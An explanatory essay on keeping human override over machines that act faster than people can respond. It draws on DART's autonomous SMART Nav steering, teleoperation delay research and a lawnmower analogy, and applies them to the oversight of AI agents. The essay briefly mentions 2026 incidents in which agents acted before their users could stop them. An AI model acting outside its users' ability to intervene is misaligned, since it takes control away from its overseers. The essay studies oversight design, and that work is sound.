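# Human Override When Machines Act Faster Than People Can Respond: DART's Onboard Navigation and AI Agents

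## When people cannot respond in time: terms and the argument from DART

The Double Asteroid Redirection Test (DART) was a NASA spacecraft that flew into the asteroid Dimorphos on 26 September 2022 to test whether a collision could shift an asteroid's orbit. DART was steering itself when it struck Dimorphos, which is about 151 metres across, at 6.14 kilometres per second. *Successful Kinetic Impact into an Asteroid for Planetary Defense* (Daly, Ernst and colleagues, 2023) reports that onboard software called SMART Nav took control of navigation four hours and five minutes before impact. The software found the asteroid in the camera's images and commanded the thrusters. Light time is the time a radio signal takes to travel one way between a spacecraft and Earth. For DART it was 38 seconds (Davis, 2022, *DART impact*), so a correction from the ground could have arrived too late.

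An override is any means by which a person can change, refuse or stop what a machine is doing. AI agents, which are AI models that carry out tasks by taking actions themselves, such as running commands or sending messages, now raise the problem of how to override a machine that acts too fast. One proposal is for people to exercise most of their authority over fast agents in advance, as DART's engineers did. Whether that is a good idea depends on how long a person takes to respond and how much time the situation allows.

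### Oversight latency and the decision window

Suppose a robot lawnmower with a camera and a phone app leaves the lawn one afternoon and heads for a flower bed while its owner is at work.

Seven things have to happen between that wrong turn and the mower stopping. The camera has to pick up the change of direction (sensing), and the picture has to reach the owner's phone (transmission). The owner has to look at the phone (noticing), work out that the mower is not just turning round at the end of a row (understanding), and choose between stopping it and driving it back (deciding). Then the command has to reach the mower (sending), and the wheels have to stop (execution). The oversight latency is the total time these steps take, from an event to the moment a human response to it takes effect.

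The decision window is the time from the first sign of a problem to the last moment at which a response can change the outcome. For the mower, it closes when the blades reach the flowers. A live override, in which someone reacts to what the machine is doing now, works only if the oversight latency is shorter than the decision window. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of how AI catastrophes might unfold, sets much the same condition for any response that depends on recognizing a problem. Warnings have to reach someone able to act, and the response has to work in the time available. A late response may still prevent further harm, though it doesn't undo the harm already done, as when stopping the mower in the middle of the bed saves half the flowers.

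Suppose the mower is 15 metres from the flower bed and moves at half a metre per second, which gives a window of 30 seconds. Suppose also that sensing takes 1 second, transmission 1, noticing 20, understanding 120 (the owner has to open the app, find the camera and compare the view with the map), deciding 10, sending 1 and execution 2. The latency is then 155 seconds, so the stop comes about two minutes too late. If a perfect connection carried pictures and commands instantly, the latency would still be 153 seconds and the mower would still destroy the flowers.

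Replacing the raw picture with an alert labelled "off the lawn" would help by shortening the 120 seconds. A slower mower would also help. At 9 centimetres per second, it would take 167 seconds to reach the bed, so the same owner would stop it in time, but mowing the lawn would take much longer.

In real systems too, distance explains only a small part of the delay, even before counting the human parts. *Teleoperation With Time Delay* (Penin and Matsumoto, 2002) surveyed ways for people on the ground to operate robot arms in orbit. A signal needs at least 0.4 seconds to reach low Earth orbit and return, but the delay in practice is usually 5 to 7 seconds, mainly because computers in the relay stations process the data on the way.

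With AI agents, the parts of a human response to worry about are noticing and understanding. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that agents produce intermediate steps faster than their users can meaningfully review them. To follow along, a user has to track the agent's written reasoning, its plans, the tools it picks and the inputs it gives them. That takes situation awareness, the human-factors term for perceiving and comprehending the relevant state of things, and people lose it when they go from doing a job to watching one. Mitchell and her co-authors connect this with what Lisanne Bainbridge in 1983 called an irony of automation: the more the machine can do, the less prepared its operator is to step in. Theirs is a position paper, and much of its evidence comes from other kinds of automation and from developers' accounts of their own work.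 If the paper is right, oversight latency grows as the agent gets more reliable and the user gets out of practice.

### Five kinds of override

The mower's owner can keep control in several ways, which differ in when the owner decides and what happens if the owner does nothing.

| Kind of override | In the garden | When the person decides | If the person does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live steering | The owner drives the mower from the phone | Continuously, while it moves | It halts or rolls straight on, depending on its design |
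| Approval | The mower stops at the edge of the lawn until the owner taps "yes" | Before the action | It stays where it is |
| Veto | The phone shows "crossing the path in 60 seconds" and a cancel button | Between the notice and the deadline | It crosses |
| Emergency stop | The owner presses a red button | After seeing trouble | It keeps mowing |
| Preset limit | A buried wire around the flower bed cuts the motor | Days or months earlier | The wire works anyway |

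Approval and veto both put a question to a person before the machine acts, but they have opposite results when the person is slow. An owner who needs two and a half minutes to react will miss every one-minute veto notice, and the mower will treat the silence as consent. Under approval, the mower waits for an answer, so the same slowness only delays the mowing. This works for mowing because the task can wait, but a spacecraft closing on an asteroid cannot stop until it receives an answer.

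The preset limit is the only one of the five that does not depend on the owner's reactions on the day, but it does depend on the owner's foresight. If someone plants a new bed in spring, the wire does not go round it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out that automated limits can interrupt an activity before anyone fully understands its causes. The mower's motor therefore cuts out at the wire whether the fault is a broken compass or a bad map.

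People tend to call most of these arrangements "human in the loop". *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a survey of AI agents, separates the roles that phrase covers. The person might set a goal, approve a plan, confirm a transaction, watch a stream of activity, step in during execution, inspect the result or investigate an incident afterwards. Each role gives the person different information and a different delay. Someone who approves a high-level plan cannot catch a mistake in a low-level detail. For example, the owner who agreed to "mow the garden" never saw the route through the tulips. If the agent has already done something irreversible by the time it asks, the survey calls the exchange "notification rather than control".

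For irreversible actions, *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) therefore calls for ways to intervene while the agent is running, such as confirmation prompts before high-impact actions. However, Mitchell and colleagues describe "approval fatigue", in which users who face repeated prompts stop paying close attention to what they approve. The agent still waits for approval, but users may give it without deciding whether the action should go ahead.

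### Supervisory control and the delay experiments

Engineers faced this problem some sixty years ago, when they considered having a person on Earth operate a mechanical hand on the Moon while watching it by television. Some had assumed that the signal delay would make this impossible. William Ferrell and Thomas Sheridan, two engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), tested that assumption with a simple task. Sheridan and Ferrell (1963) reported in *Remote Manipulative Control with Transmission Delay* that, under certain circumstances, they could use measurements made without a delay to predict how long the task would take with one.

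This regularity came from how the operators worked. Ferrell (1965), in *Remote manipulation with transmission delay*, found that most of them spontaneously adopted a "move and wait" strategy. They made a short movement without seeing its result, stopped, and waited out the full delay until the picture caught up before moving again. Continuous control did not work even with short delays. According to Penin and Matsumoto, Ferrell and his co-workers found that a delay of 0.3 seconds was enough to break an operator's hand-eye coordination.

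Move and wait is accurate but slow, and the cost is easy to write down, at least roughly:

time with delay ≈ time without delay + (number of waits × delay)

Black (1970), in *Factorial Study of Remote Manipulation with Transmission Time Delay*, checked the pattern on a more capable arm. Black delayed the operator's picture by 3.5 seconds by running one videotape through two recorders just over two feet apart. Three people stacked blocks, moved a peg from one hole to another and fitted a plate over a peg. Completion time again rose in proportion to the number of waits. The delay most affected the final positioning, which needed the greatest precision. The study had only three subjects, but its result matched Ferrell's on quite different equipment. It also helped the operators that the objects stayed still while they waited.

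In IEEE Spectrum (1967), Ferrell and Sheridan worked out what this meant for space. The round-trip delay between Earth and the Moon is about 2.6 seconds, so a job with twenty waits takes an extra 52 seconds, which is tolerable. For Mars they gave a minimum delay of 188 seconds, but that is close to the one-way light time when Mars is nearest. The round trip takes about twice as long, so the same twenty waits would add about two hours.

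Their remedy was supervisory control. The operator sets a sequence of subgoals, and a computer at the remote site runs the fast loop of sensing and acting on its own. Each command then covers more of the task, so the operator waits less often. The operator stays in a slower loop around the fast one, occasionally setting new goals, adjusting the machine's parameters and, if necessary, guiding it directly. Ferrell and Sheridan added a third loop on the operator's side, in which a local computer simulates the remote machine so that the operator can try out a command before sending it. The mower's owner is already a supervisor in this sense, choosing "back lawn, four centimetres, tonight" and leaving the mower to follow the edges.

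An early trial gave mixed results. In *A Computer Simulation Experiment of Supervisory Control of Remote Manipulation*, McCandlish (1967) had operators move a simulated block into a hole on a computer screen, either by hand or by calling up automatic routines for grasping the block, finding the hole and letting go. While a routine ran, the program ignored the operator's direct steering, but the operator could switch the routine off. Supervision had some advantages when the task was hard to do by hand, but it took more training. The routines reduced the operators' perceptual load more than they saved time. Operators tended to want the picture even while a routine ran, so they could be confident that it was doing what they had intended.

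So far the problem has been distance. Sheridan's later chapter on research needs for space, *Teleoperation, Telepresence, and Telerobotics*, makes a point that matters more for AI agents. Supervisory control also had advantages with no transmission delay, when avoiding a collision or a dropped object required quicker reactions than the human operator could provide. It can therefore help even when the machine is nearby, if the person is too slow for the task.

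### The argument from DART

DART's final approach fits the description of supervisory control closely. NASA's *SMART Nav* quotes Mark Jensenius, an engineer on the navigation team, who describes software that picks out the right asteroid, estimates corrections and commands manoeuvres, all in the service of a "higher-level directive" to hit Dimorphos. People supplied the directive and the software closed the loop. The argument from DART to AI agents has four premises, the last of which doubles as its conclusion:

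1. Ground control could not close DART's steering loop in time.
2. People therefore exercised their authority over DART's steering beforehand.
3. Some AI agents act in decision windows shorter than the oversight latency of the people responsible for them.
4. So people should design the override of those agents beforehand as well.

Premise 1 rests on the light time. An image took 38 seconds to reach Earth, and a correction took another 38 to reach DART. DART travelled about 467 kilometres in those 76 seconds, which include no time for anyone to look at the image. Premise 2 concerns the terminal phase, DART's last four hours, when SMART Nav navigated DART towards a goal that people had set long before.

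Two expert judgements support premise 3, but neither compares a measured latency with a measured window. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), a legal analysis, argues that effective oversight is difficult when agents operate at superhuman speed and scale, especially when several of them interact, and that emergency kill switches and rollbacks might not work. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) goes further, calling it impossible for humans to approve each action as agents' chains of actions grow longer and more complex. The Singapore statement is also about the number and complexity of actions, which can overwhelm a reviewer even when no single action is urgent. But the premise is only about "some" agents, and two incidents in 2026, in which agents acted before their users could stop them, may be examples.

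Premise 4 can mean two things. Every override in the table takes some work in advance, since even a red button has to be installed. On a weak reading, designing override beforehand means building good approval points and stop buttons, which people still use live. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* recommends something similar, with human decisions at defined points, matched to how risky and how reversible the action is. On a strong reading, people decide what the agent may do before it starts, a mechanism enforces that decision, and nobody expects to be consulted while the agent runs. DART's engineers did this with the steering. The analogy supports more than ordinary good design only if Premise 4 is read in the strong sense.

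## How DART steered itself into Dimorphos

Engineers at the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory (APL) in Maryland, which built and operated DART, could not steer the spacecraft live. They had to decide in advance how software would recognise an asteroid that nobody had seen clearly, and when the software should fire the thrusters. They began work on the steering software years before the launch in November 2021 and were still adjusting the spacecraft for it in the last month before impact.

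### A dim moon beside a bright asteroid

Dimorphos is the moon of Didymos, an asteroid about five times as wide. *DART Mission* (Adams, Smith and colleagues, 2023) gives the distance between their centres as 1.18 kilometres. Before the approach, the shape of Dimorphos was unknown. Daly and colleagues report that radar had suggested a width of about 150 metres, give or take 30, while measurements of its brightness had suggested 171 metres.

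DART's only camera was a telescope called DRACO, whose field of view was a little over half the width of the full Moon. In APL's feature *SMART Nav*, Jensenius compared using it to "looking through six-and-a-half soda straws taped together". When SMART Nav took over, DART was about 90,000 kilometres out, and each pixel covered roughly 440 metres. Dimorphos was about a third of a pixel wide, next to the brighter Didymos, which was less than two pixels wide. The software could not distinguish the two until 73 minutes before impact.

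The spacecraft was also sluggish. According to APL, its thrusters could accelerate it by only about a ten-thousandth of the acceleration of gravity on Earth, which adds one millimetre per second to its speed every second. The farthest that constant thrust can move the arrival point sideways is

sideways shift = ½ × acceleration × (time left)²

That comes to about 4.4 kilometres with 50 minutes to go, 700 metres with 20 minutes to go, and 11 metres with two and a half minutes to go.

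If DART was heading for the centre of Didymos, it needed about 26 minutes of continuous thrust to hit the centre of Dimorphos instead. The window for changing targets ran from 73 to about 26 minutes before impact, or about 47 minutes. That was far longer than the 76 seconds needed for a picture to reach Earth and a command to return, but the finer corrections after the switch had less and less time to work. The team allowed some margin, with an informal deadline for tracking Dimorphos of 35 minutes before impact, according to *NASA’s Double Asteroid Redirection Test (DART) DRACO* by Fletcher, Ernst and colleagues.

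### One cycle of SMART Nav

SMART Nav repeated five steps about once a second for almost four hours. *Final Technical Report to the National Aeronautics and Space Administration* (Adams, Chabot and colleagues, 2023) describes the steps in order.

The software first looked for groups of bright pixels, which the team called blobs. A chip compared the pixels of each new image with a brightness threshold and grouped neighbouring pixels that exceeded it. Fletcher and colleagues calculate that a lower threshold of 60 brightness units would have picked out Dimorphos 82 minutes before impact, nine minutes earlier than the setting used in flight. But a lower threshold also lets in more specks that aren't asteroids. Even with the flight setting, some detections may have been radiation hits on the camera, according to *NASA’s Double Asteroid Redirection Test (DART) SMART Nav*, a poster by Chen, Jensenius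 and colleagues on the software's performance.

Next, the chip calculated each blob's center, size and brightness. When a blob covered several pixels, the chip could locate its center to within a fraction of a pixel.

The third step was to choose the target. The software used its history of the blobs and the direction the spacecraft was pointing to match a blob in one image with the same object in the next. An object that appeared in three images out of five counted as a stable track. The software first targeted the largest or brightest blob, which was Didymos, then switched to Dimorphos once it had a reliable track of the smaller asteroid.

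A speck of noise or an unknown second moon could have confused this choice, so the software accepted a blob as Dimorphos only if it lay inside a certain area of the image. Chen and colleagues explain that this area was at first based on the predicted positions of the two asteroids relative to each other. The prediction came from astronomers, whose telescope observations fixed Dimorphos's place in its orbit to within 6.6 degrees, or about 140 metres, according to the final report. The area in effect limited what DART could aim at, and people on the ground had set it long before the camera could show them Dimorphos.

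The fourth step, guidance, predicted how far DART would miss its target by. It used proportional navigation, a method from missile guidance. Sailors use the same idea when they watch an approaching ship's bearing, which stays the same if the ships are going to collide and drifts if they will pass each other. *Double Asteroid Redirection Test*, an early design study for the mission by Atchison, Jensenius and colleagues, applies this to spacecraft. When two objects are on a collision course and not accelerating, the direction from one to the other stays fixed at any distance. A missile using proportional navigation therefore accelerates in proportion to how fast that direction, the line of sight, is turning.

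For small angles, the turning rate also gives the miss distance:

predicted miss ≈ closing speed × (time to impact)² × turning rate of the line of sight

Suppose DART has 50 minutes to go and is on course to miss the centre of Dimorphos by 1.18 kilometres. The formula gives a turning rate of about 0.02 millionths of a radian per second. At that rate, Dimorphos drifts across the camera's view by one pixel roughly every four minutes. Two images taken a second apart cannot show such a slow drift, so the software had to combine many images.

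It combined them with an extended Kalman filter. A Kalman filter is a procedure for updating an estimate as noisy measurements come in. It stores the current estimate and a figure for how uncertain that estimate is. When a new measurement arrives, the filter moves the estimate part of the way towards it:

new estimate = old estimate + gain × (measurement − old estimate)

The gain lies between 0 and 1. It is larger when the old estimate is uncertain and smaller when the measurement is noisy. Suppose the estimated miss is 300 metres with an uncertainty of 100, and a new measurement gives 500 metres with an uncertainty of 200. The gain is 100² ÷ (100² + 200²), or 0.2, so the new estimate is 340 metres, and its uncertainty falls to about 89. The filter is called "extended" because it treats the curved relation between the angles the camera measures and the positions as a straight line near the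 current estimate.

The engineers also gave the filter a deliberately crude model of the asteroid's motion, in which Dimorphos moved in a straight line, although it was circling Didymos once every 11 hours and 55 minutes. Over 50 minutes, the curve of that orbit carries it roughly 110 metres off the straight line, most of its own width. Atchison and colleagues proposed treating this deviation as another source of random error, which the filter would keep correcting as images came in. A more complex model could have predicted the asteroid's position better and saved fuel, but the simple one didn't need an accurate starting orbit and could handle other surprises, such as an apparent shift in the asteroid's centre as it turned.

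Finally, the software decided whether to fire the thrusters by weighing the predicted miss against its uncertainty, the fuel left and the time to impact. Waiting a little brings more images and a better estimate, so an early burn may waste fuel correcting an error that doesn't exist. But the longer the software waits, the larger the burn needed to correct the same miss. To correct a 1.18-kilometre miss, a short burn has to change DART's sideways speed by about 0.4 metres per second at 50 minutes before impact, and by twice as much at 25 minutes.

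If the software determined that a burn was needed, it calculated the change in velocity and sent it to the spacecraft's ordinary control system. Richman, O'Shaughnessy and colleagues, in *DART Guidance & Control, System Performance, and Challenges*, describe a simple switch that gave the control system commands from the ground in normal operation and from SMART Nav in the terminal phase. The control system carried out both in exactly the same way.

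Less of SMART Nav's behaviour was fixed in advance than in older systems. Deep Impact, an earlier NASA mission that hit a comet, also steered itself at the end, but Atchison and colleagues note that it made three manoeuvres at preset times and that its target was 1,000 times larger than DART's. On DART, the software determined the number, timing and length of the burns. In APL's feature, Michelle Chen, who led the SMART Nav team, contrasted the system with the usual kind of spacecraft autonomy, in which a given sensor reading triggers a given response.

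However, engineers designed these algorithms by hand rather than training a model. They chose the steps, wrote the equations and set the thresholds, and the software ran on a processor about as powerful as the first PlayStation. When something went wrong in a test, they could check the blobs, the tracks and the predicted miss in turn to find the step that had failed. The output of each cycle was also limited to a command to change velocity or no command at all.

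### Simulated asteroids and a test on Jupiter's moons

The team could not test the software on real pictures of Dimorphos, so it used a simulator to generate the images that DRACO would take and fed them to the flight software, along with modelled sensor readings. These were Monte Carlo simulations, with somewhat different conditions drawn at random for each run. Peter Ericksen, a software engineer on the team, estimated before launch that the team had simulated between 10,000 and 20,000 terminal phases, usually about 300 at a time. According to APL, simulating one four-hour approach at full detail could take 12 hours.

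The simulated asteroids were shaped like spheres, squashed potatoes, dog bones and rubber ducks. Most copied real asteroids, such as 216 Kleopatra, which looks like a dog bone. The team also varied how much fuel the spacecraft lost and how much light the surface reflected, in case a bright or dark patch caused errors in the targeting step.

In early runs, DART frequently missed. Ericksen recalled that it was usually "an all-or-nothing deal": every run hit Dimorphos or every run missed, whatever the asteroid looked like. That pattern points to a mistake in the design or set-up, since bad luck would have affected only some runs. One possible mistake was getting the camera's orientation wrong, which made the spacecraft point in exactly the wrong direction. A shadow across Didymos could also make it look like two objects, so that the software picked out the wrong blob. The team adjusted the algorithms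 for each problem it found and prepared for the possibility of a small, undetected third asteroid.

All-or-nothing failures are also why the number of simulations alone is weak evidence. If 300 runs share a wrong assumption about the spacecraft, all 300 can hit the target while the real spacecraft misses, and running 3,000 more with the same assumption would not help.

The team therefore continued testing after launch. *NASA's DART SMART Nav* (Chen, Jensenius and Ericksen, 2023) reports that after each test in flight, engineers changed the simulation to match how the spacecraft had behaved, reran it to get a new estimate of the chance of hitting, and adjusted the software's settings if necessary before the next test.

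The team came closest to a rehearsal by pointing DRACO at Jupiter when one of its moons was about to pass behind or in front of the planet. They had SMART Nav track both the moon and the planet. Europa coming out from behind Jupiter looked much like Dimorphos separating from Didymos. The tests produced more than 5,000 images, according to Richman and colleagues. I-Connect007, an electronics trade publication, reported that the team had previously tested SMART Nav only in simulations on the ground. The Jupiter tests let the software work with real images from DRACO, but they exercised only detection and tracking. DART was not flying towards Europa, so the tests could not show whether a burn would bring the spacecraft closer to its target.

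### The heater that bent the spacecraft

Testing in flight also revealed a fault that could have spoiled the spacecraft's aim. SMART Nav needed the camera's exact pointing direction to convert the position of a blob in an image into a direction in space. It got this from a star tracker, a second camera used to determine the spacecraft's orientation from the stars. If the angle between the two cameras changed and the software didn't account for it, the asteroid would seem to move.

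Richman and colleagues found that the angle was changing because a heater on a nearby panel was switching on and off in a 30-minute cycle. Each time, the panel expanded and shrank a little, slightly warping the structure that held the camera and the star tracker.

The earlier formula shows why such a small movement mattered. If the alignment drifted by one pixel over 15 minutes, half a heater cycle, then with 50 minutes to impact the software would calculate a miss of about 300 metres, twice the width of Dimorphos. A slow drift was particularly dangerous because the filter averages out errors that jump about between images well, but an error that moves steadily in one direction for 15 minutes looks the same as a turning line of sight.

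The team had worried about the star tracker since before launch and had already redesigned its bracket, but they did not find the heater effect until late in the flight, after seven rounds of tests and more than 100,000 images. In the final report, Adams and colleagues credit the discovery to a simulation that engineers had fed with results from those tests.

The fault may have lasted so long partly because of how the spacecraft was tested on the ground. According to the final report, a vibration failure forced a late redesign of the telescope's mounting, so the spacecraft went through its main heat and vacuum tests without the telescope. Those tests could not have measured how heat changed the angle between the telescope and the star tracker. *DART Guidance, Navigation and Control* (O'Shaughnessy, Hefter and colleagues, 2023) adds that the team had streamlined its testing before launch to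 fit the schedule and budget.

The repair was a simple change to the onboard software that made the heater switch on and off much faster, so the panel had too little time to warm up or cool down much. Engineers replanned the last month of the mission to test the change, and released LICIACube, a small Italian satellite that DART was carrying, five days earlier than planned to make room for more tests. According to the final report, they confirmed the fix just in time for impact.

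So the authority people exercised beforehand went well beyond choosing a target. They also had to find out that a heater was bending a panel, which they could do only because the flight took ten months and they could still send the spacecraft new software.

### The last four hours

The distances here follow from DART's speed, and the events come from Daly and colleagues, Fletcher and colleagues and Adams and colleagues.

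| Time before impact | Distance to Dimorphos | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 4 h 5 min | 90,000 km | SMART Nav takes over navigation, with Didymos as its target |
| 73 min | 27,000 km | First detection of Dimorphos |
| 68 min | 25,000 km | Stable track of Dimorphos |
| 50 min | 18,000 km | Switch of target and first manoeuvre towards Dimorphos |
| 20 min | 7,400 km | The software now searches only for Dimorphos |
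| 2.5 min | 930 km | End of the last manoeuvre |
| 0 | 0 | Impact within 25 m of the asteroid's centre |

For the first three and a quarter hours, SMART Nav commanded no manoeuvres. It could steer towards Didymos while it waited for Dimorphos to appear, but the ground team's last correction had already put DART on a good course. Chen and colleagues saw the same thing in about 14 percent of their simulated runs, so the lack of manoeuvres was unusual but no cause for alarm.

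The first burn lasted 10 minutes and 25 seconds. At the acceleration APL gives, a burn of that length could move the arrival point by about 1.6 kilometres, enough to shift it from one asteroid to the other. DART thrust for a total of 28 minutes and 48 seconds, or about 60 percent of the time between the switch and the end of manoeuvring. The remaining 18 minutes or so of thrust went on smaller corrections. Some of these were needed because the software used a crude straight-line model, which it had to keep correcting as Dimorphos moved along its orbit and the light on its surface changed.

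The engineers stopped the thrusters two and a half minutes before impact to keep the images sharp. With solar panels stretching about 18 metres from end to end, DART shook during every manoeuvre, which blurred the images. Stopping early made little difference to where DART hit, since the thrusters could have moved the impact point by only about 11 metres in that time. Shadows between the rocks on Dimorphos were also starting to break its image into several blobs, which made the navigation algorithm less dependable because it relied on the asteroid appearing as one bright patch.

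DART struck Dimorphos at 23:14 UTC. One solar panel hit a boulder 6.5 metres long just before the body of the spacecraft hit the surface between that boulder and another. Chen and colleagues measured the impact point as 1.73 metres from the centre of the sunlit part of Dimorphos and 25 metres from the centre of the whole asteroid. The two distances differ because part of the asteroid was in shadow, and the software steered towards the middle of the bright area in its images. That point was close enough to the asteroid's true centre for this kind of test.

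The measurements taken during DART's approach are better evidence of SMART Nav's reliability than the hit itself, because a system that missed one time in three would still have a two-thirds chance of succeeding on its only attempt. The team compared the live data with its simulations, and Chen and colleagues report that the predicted miss distance stayed well within the simulated range. The software behaved as its designers expected for hours before the result was known, and those expectations already included what they had learned from the heater.

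They were much less successful at predicting what the collision would do to the asteroid. Some simulations published in 2024 suggested that DART might have left no distinct crater (Starr, 2026, *First Close-Up Images of Asteroid Struck by NASA Reveal a Giant Crater*). In November 2026, the European Space Agency's Hera spacecraft found a crater that spans the asteroid's entire width and has flattened the side DART struck, according to ESA's *Hera reveals stadium-sized asteroid crater from spacecraft impact* (2026). Dimorphos is now tumbling in its orbit, and hundreds of boulders are circling the two asteroids.

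## What ground control could still change during DART's approach

The team at APL could have taken back control of DART until about half an hour before impact. DART's weak thrusters would have needed most of that half hour to change its course. The radio delay, which was part of the reason DART steered itself, accounted for little more than a minute of that time.

### Why the team put the steering on board

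In the mission's final report, Adams and colleagues give delay as one reason for steering from on board. They write in the summary that corrections from the ground could have arrived too late. In the navigation chapter they go further, writing that ground commands could not have met the requirement to hit Dimorphos. "We can't joystick the ride from the ground," Chen, the leader of the SMART Nav team, said in APL's feature on the software.

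The other reason is the time needed to send images. DRACO's detector had 2,560 by 2,160 pixels, recorded at 16 bits each, so a full image came to about 88 million bits before compression. On the final approach, DART's radio could send 3 million bits per second. Each full image would have taken about 30 seconds to send, while SMART Nav processed a new image every second. Sending everything in real time would have required a more complex communication system, which Adams and colleagues say would have made the mission more expensive and riskier.

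People on the ground therefore got a smaller picture, which Davis describes as 512 by 512 pixels, sent about once a second. According to APL's feature, DART cropped it from the full image so that it contained the asteroid the software was targeting. A wrong choice of target would also have changed what people saw, which could have made the software harder to check. In practice, the cropped picture was wide enough to show both asteroids for almost the whole approach. Conference slides by Adams and colleagues date the last transmitted images containing all of Didymos to two and a half minutes before impact, long after the team's last chance to intervene.

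### How long a response from Earth would have taken

*Double Asteroid Redirect Test (DART) Mission Status* (Adams, 2021), presented before launch, gave DART's planned distance from Earth at impact as 7.1 million miles. Light covers that distance in 38 seconds, which was also the actual light time on the day of impact.

APL's feature, also written before launch, gives the round trip as 1.5 minutes instead of 76 seconds. Processing time might explain the extra 14 seconds, but distance doesn't, since the planned distance was already correct. Gizmodo's *What to Expect If NASA's DART Spacecraft Misses the Asteroid* reports that computers on the ground needed roughly eight seconds to process each image after the signal arrived. Adding that to the light time gives 84 seconds, or 1.4 minutes. APL's feature describes the interval as running from a command to "registering its execution", so the figure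 may include some processing, or it may have been rounded up.

The same seven steps that delayed the lawnmower's owner apply to DART:

| Step | Time it took, or would have taken |
|---|---|
| Sensing | About 1 second between images |
| Transmission | 38 seconds of light time, then about 8 seconds of processing |
| Noticing, understanding and deciding | Usually a few hours for ordinary ground navigation |
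| Sending | 38 seconds |
| Execution | Up to about 26 minutes of thrust, if DART was heading for the wrong asteroid |

Navigators at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) in California guided DART until the last day. In their paper, *Double Asteroid Redirection Test (DART)*, Bellerose, Bhaskaran and colleagues (2023) explain that working out a spacecraft's position and course usually takes a few hours of processing. The navigators timed radio signals to measure DART's distance and used the shift in the signals' frequency to measure its speed. They combined these measurements with images of Didymos against the stars, estimated DART's path and designed a burn. APL's engineers then turned the burn into commands, and the navigators checked them.

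Navigators planned the last correction from the ground using data collected up to two days before impact, and DART fired its thrusters one day before impact. Signal travel took 76 seconds, less than a thousandth of the delay of about a day between the last measurement and the response.

The navigators' method could not have steered DART into Dimorphos even if radio signals had been instantaneous. The asteroid became detectable only 73 minutes before impact, and the navigators usually needed hours. A computer on Earth could have run the same steps as SMART Nav much faster than the navigators, but that would also have been automatic steering, with the added risk that the radio link could fail.

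People could also control DART earlier in the flight despite the delay. They corrected its course seven times with the conventional thrusters and had days or weeks for each correction.

### The override that remained

SMART Nav took control of DART four hours before impact, but the ground team could still intervene. According to APL's feature, the team could "take the reins again" if absolutely necessary until the last half hour, a sort of "point of no return" after which it could no longer step in. The team therefore had an override for about seven-eighths of the four-hour terminal phase.

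Ground control could change more during DART's approach than it could with an earlier NASA spacecraft also called DART. According to NASA, engineers had not designed the 2005 spacecraft to receive any commands.

The override relied on the switch between ground commands and SMART Nav commands. A diagram by Richman and colleagues shows that the switch's position depended on the mission phase. They don't describe how the team could take back control, but it would presumably have had to send a command to move the switch, followed by a burn.

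Ground commands and SMART Nav's commands went to the same thrusters. Switching to ground commands could therefore have corrected a bad decision by SMART Nav, such as choosing the wrong asteroid, but could not have compensated for a stuck thruster.

People also needed to see that something was wrong. The team had displays that compared live data with what simulations had led it to expect. Chen and colleagues show one that plotted the measured and predicted sizes of the two blobs. An operator could notice that a measurement had left its expected range, instead of having to judge from a few grey pixels whether the software had found the right object. This shortened the "understanding" step, as the mower's "off the lawn" alert did, but only for faults that would show up in the plotted quantities.

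The override also needed a working radio link. According to Bellerose and colleagues, ground stations tracked DART continuously for the last 30 days and used two antennas at once for the last 12 hours.

The team had prepared 21 contingencies for the terminal phase. Adams and colleagues don't list them in the final report, and some may have dealt with a failed component or a lost signal and had nothing to do with steering. According to the report, the team used the control room at APL to simulate normal and faulty approaches, practise carrying out its plans in real time and rehearse the 24 hours before the terminal phase.

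"We prepared these 21 contingencies and then we did none of them," Adams said after the impact (Bartels, 2022, *'Terror and joy'*). Because DART never needed them, nobody knows how well the override would have worked. The rehearsals are evidence that the team could carry out a plan it had already written, but much weaker evidence that it could have diagnosed an unexpected fault and sent a suitable command before the half-hour limit.

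### Nineteen minutes to object

People were most likely to want to override the choice of target. SMART Nav switched from Didymos to Dimorphos 50 minutes before impact, 20 minutes before the point of no return. Allowing for signal travel time and image processing, the team had about 19 minutes to notice and respond to a wrong choice.

That was less than the engineers had planned for. Adams and colleagues write that they expected the switch 60 to 90 minutes before impact, which would have left the team at least 29 minutes. *Positioning for Intercept*, by O'Shaughnessy, Adams and Smith, also gives a figure of about 60 minutes.

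People could have had much less time to respond. In PBS's *NASA crashes spacecraft into asteroid in attempt to knock it off course*, Adams said that DART might first see Dimorphos as early as 80 minutes before impact or as late as 35. A first sighting at 35 minutes would have left people about four minutes before the point of no return. SMART Nav would also have needed time to establish a reliable track before it switched to Dimorphos. In the actual flight, the track took five minutes, and the switch came 18 minutes after that. With a late sighting, the switch would therefore probably have come after the point of no return, and people could not have reacted to a wrong choice. The override would have been least useful if Dimorphos was dim, which is also when the software was most likely to need help.

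The team had a veto over DART's switch from aiming at Didymos to aiming at Dimorphos. If nobody responded, the software carried on towards Dimorphos, its intended target. With 19 minutes available, APL could perhaps have required approval instead, so that DART kept aiming at Didymos until someone on Earth agreed to the change. But then a broken radio link or a hesitant operator would have sent DART into the wrong asteroid.

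The early handover also helped. SMART Nav was in charge for more than three hours before it had to choose between the asteroids, and it fired no thrusters during that time. People could compare its estimates with their own predictions while they still had plenty of time to take over. A handover 73 minutes before impact, when Dimorphos first appeared, would have given them much less chance to check whether the software was working normally.

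The team had earlier planned for less supervision. In the 2014 design study, Atchison and colleagues proposed handing control to the onboard navigation system one to three hours before impact, "with limited to no human oversight".

### Why the limit was half an hour

The thrusters explain most of the half-hour limit. The calculation below is a rough estimate, and the mission team did not publish it.

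APL's feature gives DART's acceleration as a ten-thousandth of Earth's gravity. Starting with no sideways speed and thrusting continuously in one direction, the spacecraft could move its arrival point by about 1,590 metres in 30 minutes, or 176 metres in 10. DART had a mass of 579 kilograms at impact, so its thrusters pushed with a force of about 0.57 newtons, roughly the weight of an egg.

The worst steering error that people could reasonably have hoped to correct was a course for the wrong asteroid. The centres of the two asteroids were 1,180 metres apart, and the time needed to move that far is

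time = √(2 × distance ÷ acceleration) = √(2 × 1,180 ÷ 0.00098) ≈ 1,550 seconds, or about 26 minutes

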